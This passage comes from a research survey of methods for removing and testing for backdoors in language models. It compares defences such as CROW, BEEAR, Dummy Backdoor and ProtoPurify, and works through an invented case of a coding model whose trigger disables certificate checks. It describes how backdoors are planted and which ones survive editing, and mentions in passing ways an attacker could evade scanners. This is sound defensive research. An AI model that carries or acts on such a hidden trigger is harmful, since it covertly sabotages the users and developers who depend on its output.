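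Kim and colleagues set CROW's α to 5.5 for the insult and refusal backdoors. CROW nearly removed five of Gemma's six backdoors, but benchmark scores fell by a relative average of 14.80%, and the rate of harmful responses rose by 19.78 percentage points. In Qwen, benchmark scores fell by only 4.49%, but the mean attack success rate was still 63.25%.

The penalty may not fully explain the Gemma result. Kim and colleagues ran CROW at its recommended learning rate, which was five times the rate they used for clean fine-tuning. A higher rate makes each training step change the weights more, and in the tests of attention-head pruning on BERT, raising the rate worked about as well as pruning. To separate the two effects, they would have had to run clean fine-tuning at the higher rate.

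Other teams found smaller effects from CROW. In the DeCNIP comparison, it lowered the mean attack success rate (ASR) across five models from 65.18% to 44.60%. Iwahana and colleagues found that it lowered the ASR by eight percentage points for their random-string trigger, two for the Shakespearean-style trigger and one for the sentence-structure trigger.

In the *AutoBackdoor* tests, between 64% and 93% of attacks still succeeded after CROW. Li and colleagues suggest that natural triggers and responses resemble ordinary text too closely to cause an abrupt change between layers. Their CROW results fit this idea better than their pruning results did. The natural trigger remained the most successful for both planted behaviours, at 89.8% and 93.1%, while the hand-made triggers ranged from 64.3% to 85.6%. But in tests by Iwahana and colleagues, even a random string, which should be about as abrupt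 as a trigger can be, still worked 75.8% of the time.

### Training against simulated triggers

BEEAR also tries to stand in for the unknown trigger, but it searches for the disturbance that does the most harm. It alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the model fixed and find a change to its internal vectors that makes it produce the unwanted behaviour.
2. Keep that change in place and train the model to respond safely anyway.

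The defender doesn't have to find any actual text, which avoids the difficulty of searching through tokens. However, the first step requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, such as harmful answers if the defender suspects a jailbreak. A defender who has no idea what the backdoor does has nothing to search for.

Iwahana and colleagues tested BEEAR on Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns give the MT-Bench score.

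| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 8.1% | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 58.6% | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 16.2% | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The edit did not usefully repair the model for the random string, because the model could no longer hold a conversation. This team counts garbled answers as successful attacks, so nearly all the responses must have contained a refusal phrase, and the model may have started to refuse almost everything. The result for the sentence structure is more encouraging, because the ASR fell sharply and quality fell modestly.

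### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Three methods assume that different backdoors change a model in similar ways. The defender plants backdoors with known triggers and uses them to find or suppress the unknown one.

BD-VAX uses planted backdoors to locate suspicious components. To test it, Kim and colleagues trained six pairs of model variants. One model in each pair learned from 500 clean examples, and the other also learned a made-up trigger and response from 500 more. They compared the weights within each pair, suppressed the 35% of MLP channels most associated with the planted backdoors, and then repaired the model by fine-tuning it on 200 clean examples.

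Selecting 35% of channels is a far broader edit than DeCNIP's, which altered about 0.1% of neurons. Even so, benchmark scores rose by a relative 1.64% for Gemma and 3.89% for Qwen, presumably because of the repair step. BD-VAX also did considerably better than clean fine-tuning on the API key backdoors, but it was unreliable on refusals. With "Current year: 2024" as the trigger, it left an attack success rate of 3.0% in Qwen and 71.5% in Gemma.

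Iwahana and colleagues' method, Dummy Backdoor, does not search for components. The researchers first measured the average change that a trigger causes in the model's activations at each layer. For two jailbreak triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that some of this similarity may arise because the responses were alike.

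To clean a model that may contain a jailbreak backdoor, the defender trains it twice:

1. Plant a second jailbreak backdoor with a known trigger, such as "BadMagic", using 200 harmful requests and harmful answers. The training data also includes harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model stays safe on those.
2. Train the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic".

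The second step removes the dummy backdoor, which should also disable the original one if both use the same internal mechanism. The table gives the ASR of the unknown trigger on 99 prompts before and after both steps.

| Unknown trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% → 1.0% | 84.8% → 1.0% | 77.8% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% → 7.1% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 86.9% → 1.0% |
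| Sentence structure | 77.8% → 2.0% | 74.7% → 1.0% | 54.5% → 0% |

These are the best results in this section for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. MT-Bench scores rose slightly in Llama and stayed about the same in Qwen, but fell from 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 in Mistral. Ordinary refusal training left much higher attack success rates in Llama, so training on refusals alone doesn't explain the effect. To measure how much planting the dummy backdoor helps, the researchers would need to run the second step without the first.

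The method also removed insult backdoors from Mistral, reducing the ASR from at least 96% to 3% or less. But the dummy must match the unknown backdoor's purpose, and a dummy insult backdoor did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know the purpose could plant several dummies, one for each suspected behaviour. They didn't test this, or test attackers who design a backdoor to behave differently from the dummy.

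ProtoPurify, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, applies the same idea to the weights. They train pairs of models from one base, one model with a backdoor and one without, and subtract the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's. Averaging these differences over several attacks gives a "prototype" of what backdoors do to weights. To clean a suspect model, they subtract the base model's weights from its own and split the result into separate components. They then shrink the components that line up with the prototype:

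new strength = (1 − α) × old strength

Setting α = 1 removes the component. Subtracting a clean model matters because fine-tuning on any task changes the weights. When Chen and colleagues built the prototype from backdoored models alone, the edit also removed what the models had learned about the task. In two of four tests on an emotion dataset, accuracy fell to 6% or less.

ProtoPurify left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 10% in Llama-3-8B and 14% in Mistral-7B across five classification datasets and four attacks. Llama's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on average. According to the abstract, the method reduces the ASR to below 10%, but it did so in only 16 of the 40 tests.

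ProtoPurify requires the defender to have the base model the attacker started from, and that model must be clean, though Chen and colleagues describe their assumptions as minimal. Going back to the base model would also remove the backdoor, so ProtoPurify is useful only if the suspect model has learned something worth keeping. It can't remove a backdoor that was already in the base model, for example from poisoned pretraining data.

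### Storing weights with fewer bits

Quantisation requires no data. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its group, so the defender rounds it to the nearest one, hoping to erase the small changes that created the backdoor.

There is a reason to doubt this. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and the attacker has raised many weights by 0.02. A weight that went from 0.41 to 0.43 rounds to 0.4 either way, so its change disappears. A weight that went from 0.44 to 0.46 now rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.4, so its change grows to 0.1. If the original weights are spread evenly, about 80% of the changes vanish and 20% become five times as large:

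average change after rounding = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

Quantisation rounds each weight, which adds noise, but a backdoor that depends on the combined effect of many weights can survive it.

The results fit this account. In the DeCNIP comparison, 4-bit quantisation lowered the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 65.18% to 52.27%. The ASR fell most in Gemma-2, from 30.01% to 12.74%, but rose in Qwen3 from 64.55% to 67.01%. Iwahana and colleagues found that quantisation reduced the ASR by one, five and nine percentage points for their three triggers, with slightly lower MT-Bench scores. Quantisation may incidentally weaken a backdoor, but defenders have no reason to rely on it.

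### Merging with another model

Merging averages the weights of two models with the same structure. If both come from the same base W₀, and training changed one by Δ_backdoored and the other by Δ_clean, the merged weights are:

W = W₀ + (1 − t) × Δ_backdoored + t × Δ_clean

Merging with a clean model at t = 0.5 halves the weight changes that created the backdoor. Whether that is enough depends on how strong the backdoor was. Suppose the planted response appears whenever the model's tendency towards it is at least 5. Halving a tendency of 8 gives 4, which stops the response, but halving a tendency of 12 gives 6, which does not. This is a simplification, because a model's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Merging also weakens whatever else the backdoored model had learned, unless the clean model learned it too.

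Chen and colleagues tested LETHE, a defence that trains a small clean model and merges it with the backdoored one. On the classification tasks, it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 26% in Llama-3-8B and 36% in Mistral-7B. In Llama, the ASR ranged from 0.3% to 85.8%. Average accuracy fell from 82% to 68% in Llama and from 83% to 61% in Mistral. Chen and colleagues also describe LETHE as ineffective on open-ended conversations.

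LETHE combines merging with adding relevant, harmless information to the prompt, so some of its effect may come from the added text. The attack could return if someone used the merged model without that text. Li and colleagues' DeCNIP paper cites work that found a related technique, fine-mixing, effective against backdoors in LoRA adapters. Fine-mixing mixes the backdoored weights with clean ones and then fine-tunes the result.

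### Requirements, results and side effects

All the methods below require access to the weights. The results come from different models and backdoors, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | What else the defender needs | Typical ASR afterwards | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Ordinary prompts and answers | 0% to 23% for insults; 92% to 100% for refusals and API keys | Little benchmark loss with 100 general examples; large accuracy losses in some classification tests |
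| Fine-tuning on safe answers | Harmful requests with safe answers | For jailbreaks, 1% to 3% in three models and over 50% in two | Nearly eliminated coding ability in Qwen2.5 |
| OSFT | The trigger, and prompts on which the backdoor acts | 0% to 1% for insults and refusals; 84% to 92% for API keys, without suitable prompts | 12 to 19 points more harmful responses after removing refusal backdoors |
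| CROW | Ordinary prompts and answers | Mean of 5% in Gemma-3 and 63% in Qwen3-4B; 45% across five other models | 14.8% benchmark loss and 20 points more harmful responses in Gemma-3 |
| BEEAR | Ordinary prompts and examples of the bad behaviour | 8% to 59% for jailbreaks | From a modest loss of quality to a nearly unusable model |
| BD-VAX | Ordinary prompts and answers, and enough computing power to train several variants | Mean of 38% in Gemma-3 and 28% in Qwen3-4B | Slightly higher benchmark scores, but a large change in ordinary output |
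| Dummy Backdoor | The kind of behaviour planted, with examples of bad and good responses | 0% to 7% for jailbreaks | Lower conversation scores in Mistral; unreliable if the dummy has a different purpose |
| ProtoPurify | The clean base model, and pairs of clean and backdoored models | Mean of 10% to 14% for wrong categories | Small average loss of accuracy, larger in some tests |
| 4-bit quantisation | Nothing | Mean of 52%, down from 65%, for jailbreaks | Slightly lower conversation scores |
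| Merging, as in LETHE | Clean data for the task and a clean model to merge | Mean of 26% to 36% for wrong categories | Accuracy 14 to 21 points lower |

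## Testing whether the edited model is clean

Most of the results so far come from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves and knew what to look for. A defender who has edited a suspect model may know one trigger and nothing about any others. The seven tests below give that defender some evidence of whether the model is clean. The defender should run them on the exact weights that will be deployed, because later pruning or quantisation can change what the model does.

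An invented example shows how the results fit together. A company downloads a coding model with 8 billion weights that another firm fine-tuned from a public base model. The company trusts the base model and has a copy of it. After a security incident, its engineers discover that the phrase "Release branch: Orion" makes the model turn off certificate checks in the network code it writes, so programs no longer confirm which server they are connected to. The trigger works on 97% of requests. The engineers use it to pick out about 0.1% of the model's neurons, damp those neurons, and start testing.

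### Test 1: The known trigger on new prompts

The defender adds the trigger to prompts that played no part in the edit and counts the planted responses. Suppose there are none in n trials. If the true attack success rate (ASR) were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a success | 95% upper limit on the ASR |
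|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 712 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

NEEDLE's 0% attack success rate for the API key backdoors came from 200 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Whether that is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. At 1.5%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰).

The limit covers only the trigger tested and prompts like those in the sample. Backdoors often work on a wider range of prompts. Hughes and colleagues trained models to stop refusing on one set of harmful requests, and the triggers also worked on three other sets. When they trained a model to call code safe after a trigger word, the word made it call other things safe too. The sample should therefore include prompts unlike those on which the defender first saw the behaviour. It also needs enough different prompts,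 because ten answers to each of 20 prompts are not 200 independent trials.

In the example, none of 200 new coding requests with the trigger produces the insecure code, so the upper limit is 1.5%.

### Test 2: Partial, moved and reworded triggers

An edit can stop the exact trigger phrase from working while a fragment or paraphrase still works, so the defender should test those too. The defender should also vary where the trigger appears. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration of Lazarus in which an agent worked normally for three turns, then issued the attacker's command when a server returned a "connection refused" error. Nobody had typed the trigger into a prompt. For an agent, the tests should therefore include triggers in files, web pages and error messages, and in later turns of a conversation.

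The engineers run each variation 200 times on three models.

| Variation | Before the edit | Edited model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Orion" alone | 61% | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| The phrase in lower case | 95% | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| The phrase at the end of the request | 93% | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| "We're shipping the Orion branch" | 40% | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| The phrase inside a file that the model opens | 88% | 3 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

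The second column is needed because engineers can't use a variation that never activated the backdoor to check whether the edit worked. To be 95% confident in the limits for all five variations at once, they can calculate each limit at 99% confidence, which raises the limit for zero successes in 200 trials from 1.5% to 2.3%.

The three failures in the last row could be chance, since coding models sometimes write insecure code without a backdoor. If the edited and base models were equally likely to do so, all three failures would come from the edited model one time in eight. The engineers therefore test that variation on 1,000 new requests. The edited model turns off the checks in 14 and the base model in one. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,000 comparisons, so some of the backdoor has survived. The edited model's ASR on this variation is about 1.4%, with an upper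 limit of 2.2%.

Had every variation passed, the result would still cover only the variations that someone thought of.

### Test 3: A new trigger search

The defender runs a trigger search on the edited model because the model may contain a second backdoor, or the edit may have left another way to trigger the first.

The defender should also run the same search on the clean base model and on the suspect model before the edit. Running it on the base model shows how many ordinary jailbreaks or other harmless strings the search turns up. Running it on the unedited suspect model tests the search itself, because that model contains a trigger the defender already knows. If the search misses that trigger, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none remain.

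Even a search that sometimes works provides limited reassurance. The best method that Hughes and colleagues tried recovered 42% of planted triggers, so it missed 58%. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 10% chance of a second backdoor, and the search never raises false alarms. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is still:

(0.1 × 0.58) ÷ (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9) ≈ 6%

A scanner that looks for triggers in memorised training data, as Microsoft's does, may still find the old trigger after a successful edit, because an edit can stop a behaviour without erasing the model's memory of the poisoned text. The defender has to check whether each string the scanner finds still activates a backdoor.

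In the example, the search recovers "Orion" in seven of ten runs on the unedited model. On the edited model, the best string it finds produces insecure code in two of 200 requests, compared with one of 200 for the best string on the base model. The engineers count this as a pass, though it is weak evidence against triggers that are harder to find than "Orion".

### Test 4: Planted controls

The tests so far examine one model. Planted controls instead measure how reliable the defender's procedure is. One team puts several kinds of backdoor into copies of the model, another team tries to remove them without knowing the triggers, and the first team counts how many still work.

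In the example, the engineers plant one backdoor in each of 24 copies of the model and repeat their whole procedure on each copy, including the search for a trigger. They decide in advance that a backdoor has survived if its attack success rate is above 5%.

| Kind of backdoor | Planted | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | 6 | 0 |
| Two phrases that must appear together | 6 | 1 |
| A writing style | 6 | 3 |
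| A direct edit to a few neurons | 6 | 1 |

Five of the 24 controls (21%) survive, but that average depends on the mixture the engineers chose. The separate rows are more useful, although each covers only a few controls. None of the six fixed-phrase controls survives, but the true survival rate for fixed phrases could still be as high as 39%. Getting that upper limit below 5% would take 59 fixed-phrase controls with no survivors.

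A defender can also apply the original edit, aimed at the known trigger, to copies of the model that contain a second backdoor. This measures how much the edit happens to protect against backdoors that nobody has found. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar measurement with retraining. Removing one known backdoor from models that contained several also removed 52 of the 60 others. A defender who tested only the known trigger would have missed the eight (13%) that remained.

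The same study gives a reason to plant controls only in copies. Across 115 experiments, training a new backdoor with a harmless response into a model erased about 56% of the existing backdoors. If the engineers planted a control in the model they meant to use, they might disturb the backdoor they were trying to measure.

Controls that are too easy to remove can make a procedure look better than it is. Hughes and colleagues argue that the low-compute fine-tuning most researchers use produces backdoors unlike those a serious attacker would plant, and that it often noticeably damages the model. They also trained some backdoored models to match clean models' activations on poisoned examples. Such controls would be a harder test for methods that depend on differences in activations, such as DeCNIP and NEEDLE.

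### Test 5: Relearning

An edited model may no longer show a backdoor behaviour but still contain most of what produced it. One way to test for this is to train a copy on a few poisoned examples and measure how quickly the backdoor returns.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on image classifiers. They took models that various defences had apparently cleaned and trained them for five passes on 1,000 images. These included some poisoned images, less than 1% of the number used in the original attack. Backdoors returned after every defence that didn't use the real trigger. The retraining raised the average attack success rate by about 82 percentage points in models treated with ANP, a pruning method, and by about 85 points in those treated with FST, a fine-tuning method.

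After the same training, ASR stayed low in clean models and in models that Min and colleagues had first repaired by training them on real triggered images with correct labels. In one group of classifiers, the relearning test raised the repaired models' average ASR only from 1.3% to 2.2%. Training directly against the trigger therefore seems to have removed more of the backdoor than the other defences did, although all of them had produced a low ASR at first.

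Min and colleagues also mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the original backdoored model. For most defences, the ASR rose above 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored model. For models repaired with real triggered images, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored share exceeded about 80%. A defender can run this check without training, since it needs only the two sets of weights and the trigger.

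Min and colleagues left language models to future work. Language models can learn a new backdoor from very few examples (90 in MetaBackdoor), so relearning a backdoor quickly doesn't prove that any of it survived the edit. The speed of relearning is hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison.

The engineers in the example therefore compare three cases at several sample sizes. They teach the old trigger to the edited model, teach the old trigger to the clean base model, and teach the edited model the same behaviour with a new trigger, "Ticket class: Heron".

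| Poisoned examples | Edited model, old trigger | Edited model, new trigger | Base model, old trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 64% | 9% | 1% |
| 25 | 91% | 38% | 6% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 83% |

With 100 examples, all three learn the backdoor, so a test at that size alone would have been nearly useless. With ten, the edited model learns the old trigger much faster than the new one, so it has kept some of the connection between "Orion" and the insecure code. It also learns the new trigger faster than the base model learns the old one. This may mean that it has kept some tendency to write the insecure code, or that a model already fine-tuned on code picks up coding habits more quickly.

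A model can fail this test even if its backdoor doesn't work now. The result matters most if someone will fine-tune the model again on data that an attacker could influence. The backdoor may also be a risk without further training. Min and colleagues used a retrained copy to design small changes to images that reactivated backdoors in the repaired models, raising the ASR by 66 percentage points on average. Nobody has shown the same for text, where an attacker can't make such tiny changes to an input.

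Slow relearning does not prove that the edit removed the backdoor, either. A damaged model may learn everything slowly, and the test covers only the trigger in the poisoned examples.

### Test 6: Comparing the weights with a trusted base

A defender who has the base model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model and examine the difference. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends doing this for every checkpoint before deployment and after each update. According to Microsoft, ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implant like Lazarus makes large changes to a few weight vectors.

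Suppose fine-tuning changes the output vectors of 12,000 neurons by a length of about 0.02 each, and an attacker changes seven more by a length of 3. The squared changes add up as follows:

fine-tuning: 12,000 × 0.02² = 4.8

implant: 7 × 3² = 63

The seven neurons account for 93% of the total, so they would be at the top of a list of neurons sorted by how much each one changed. The defender could then remove the implant by copying the original vectors back from the base model.

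How often this works in practice is unknown. Zeng and colleagues published detection rates for scans without a reference model, but no published rates have turned up for scans that compare a model with its base. In ITPro's report, Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam criticises Microsoft for recommending AI agents as auditors without giving detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He adds that a scanner that catches experimental edits might still miss those of an attacker who had designed around it. An attacker could also try to spread an implant over more neurons to make each change smaller.

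Backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning are harder to spot by the size of the weight changes. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the weight changes from clean and poisoned training in models that take images as well as text. They broke each set of changes into its main directions, ordered by size, and found that the sizes were nearly identical. Among the five largest directions from each, most lay within 30° of a matching direction, but one in the poisoned model was more than 70° away. Removing such directions reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

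To find the suspicious directions, a defender needs to know what clean fine-tuning would have looked like. Yang and colleagues approximated this by training the base model for a few steps on a small set of clean examples. After two steps, the directions they found had a cosine similarity of over 0.97 to those found with a fully trained clean model. However, the main tests were on the small module that passes image information to the language model, and the triggers were in the images, so the method may not work as well on a language model's own weights.

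They also measured how much of the change along these directions remained after each defence. Four existing methods, including Fine-Pruning and clean fine-tuning, left at least 93% of the change's squared size, while their own method, OrthoPurify, left at most 17%. The measure favours OrthoPurify, which works by removing exactly those directions, but a defender could still use it to detect early that an edit has lowered the ASR without removing the underlying weight change.

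Comparing a model with its base cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the base. In the example, the engineers compared the downloaded model with its base and found no neuron that had changed by more than four times the typical amount, but the downloaded model had a backdoor that worked 97% of the time. A clean result from this comparison rules out only a crudely implanted backdoor.

### Test 7: Ordinary ability and refusals

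A model that can no longer write code would pass most of the earlier tests. The defender therefore has to check that the edited model still does its job, refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

The result can depend on the benchmark. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data and found that accuracy on three common benchmarks barely differed on average. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Those differences came from planting backdoors, but a weight edit could have similarly uneven effects.

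Small benchmarks can also hide real losses. In the example, the model solves 117 of 164 coding problems before the edit and 113 afterwards. It newly fails nine problems and newly solves five. If the edit made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time. The engineers can't conclude that the edit did harm, but the result is consistent with a true loss of up to seven percentage points.

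Given 300 harmful requests without the trigger, the model complies with 12 before the edit and 15 afterwards. The engineers accept both results, but neither is evidence about whether the backdoor is gone.

### Deciding what to do with the model

The engineers had planned to run the model as an agent that reads files from public code repositories. They rejected this plan because, in Test 2, the trigger still worked in about 1.4% of cases when it was inside a file. At that rate, an attacker who got the trigger into 100 files would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

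The engineers keep the edited model, although discarding it would be safest, because the base model is much less useful and solves only 82 of the 164 coding problems. They restrict the edited model to suggesting code to developers, who review every suggestion, and an automatic filter blocks any code that turns off certificate checks. They also forbid further fine-tuning on outside data because of the relearning result.

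The automatic check protects only against the known behaviour, and Test 4 suggested that the engineers' search could have missed backdoors triggered by a writing style. The engineers therefore also limit what the model can do. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting their internet access and having a person approve risky actions. These limits reduce the harm from a backdoor even if nobody has found it.

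The engineers could later repeat the edit using activations from requests with the trigger inside a file. They would then need new prompts for every test, because an edit tuned on the old prompts would probably pass even if the backdoor remained. Before deploying the model as an agent, they would want the backdoor never to activate in at least 3,000 trials with the trigger in files, and the model to relearn the old trigger no faster than it learns a new one.

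### Backdoors that testing cannot detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that certain classifiers can contain backdoors that no practical test would detect. In their setting, a dishonest company trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any input to flip the classifier's answer.

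The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can verify. The altered classifier behaves differently from the original only when the input carries a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only send inputs to the classifier can't feasibly find one on which the two differ. This proof doesn't cover a defender who can read the weights.

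The second construction applies to random Fourier features, a learning method that transforms the data using random numbers and then trains a simple classifier on the result. The attacker follows the method correctly on the client's own data but chooses the supposedly random numbers dishonestly. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored classifier from one trained honestly, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems, also used in cryptography, are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for simple networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

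Neither white-box construction covers a transformer trained on text. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also proved a limit on what an attacker can achieve through poisoned data alone. Suppose training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model when to activate its backdoor. A defender with 1,000 similar examples, labelled by whether they contain the trigger, can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to teach a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from the same number of examples.

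Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. For one backdoor, the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. For another, the trigger depended on all 16 numbers, combined using secret weights. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but both they and the defender's models did no better than guessing on new ones.

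The proof requires the defender to already have enough labelled examples of the trigger, which is a demanding condition. Kaneko also says the proof concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness in training, as Goldwasser and colleagues do.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

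A backdoor may be removable even if it is undetectable. The 2022 proofs show that a defender can't tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one. But the defender can still remove the backdoor with a procedure that produces a clean classifier from either kind. One such procedure is to throw the classifier away and train a new one with honestly chosen random numbers. It is harder to find a procedure that takes less work than retraining.

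Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive a few more steps of training. The defender also can't confirm that such a backdoor is gone by testing the finished classifier, because a test that could do this would also detect the backdoor, which is meant to be undetectable. To be confident, the defender would need a proof that the removal procedure works, or would have to test the procedure on backdoors planted as controls, whose keys the defender holds.

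Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found procedures with such proofs for some simple tasks. They compare the idea to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u and calculates:

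(x + u) + (y − u)

Suppose the program works modulo 100 and an attacker has corrupted its answer to 17 + 25. With u = 60, the defender asks for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60, which are 77 and 65 modulo 100. The program then adds 77 and 65 to get 42, the right answer, without receiving the corrupted question. If each addition is correct 85% of the time and errors are spread at random, all three are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

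A similar method works for models that predict a number when the true relationship is close to a straight line. Suppose the right answer is 3x + 2 and the attacker has changed the model's prediction at x = 10 from 32 to 0. The defender asks for predictions at two random points, x = 4 and x = 6, and gets 14 and 20. The line through them gives 32 at x = 10. The defender repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median of the estimates, which protects against the few other predictions the attacker may have changed.

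The points have to come from the whole range of inputs. Testing only inputs close to x = 10 could fail, because an attacker can corrupt all of them with little effect on the model's overall accuracy. Testing small variations of a prompt has the same weakness.

These methods don't change the model's weights. For another class of functions, Goldwasser and colleagues can build a new model. They use the suspect model only to identify which mathematical components matter, then estimate the size of each one from fresh data, so the attacker's choices have almost no influence on the result.

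All these proofs depend on knowing something about the correct answers, for example that they lie close to a line or a polynomial. Nobody has a comparable description of the correct response to a request for a program or an essay, so the proofs don't extend to language models that generate text. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work on real-world models.
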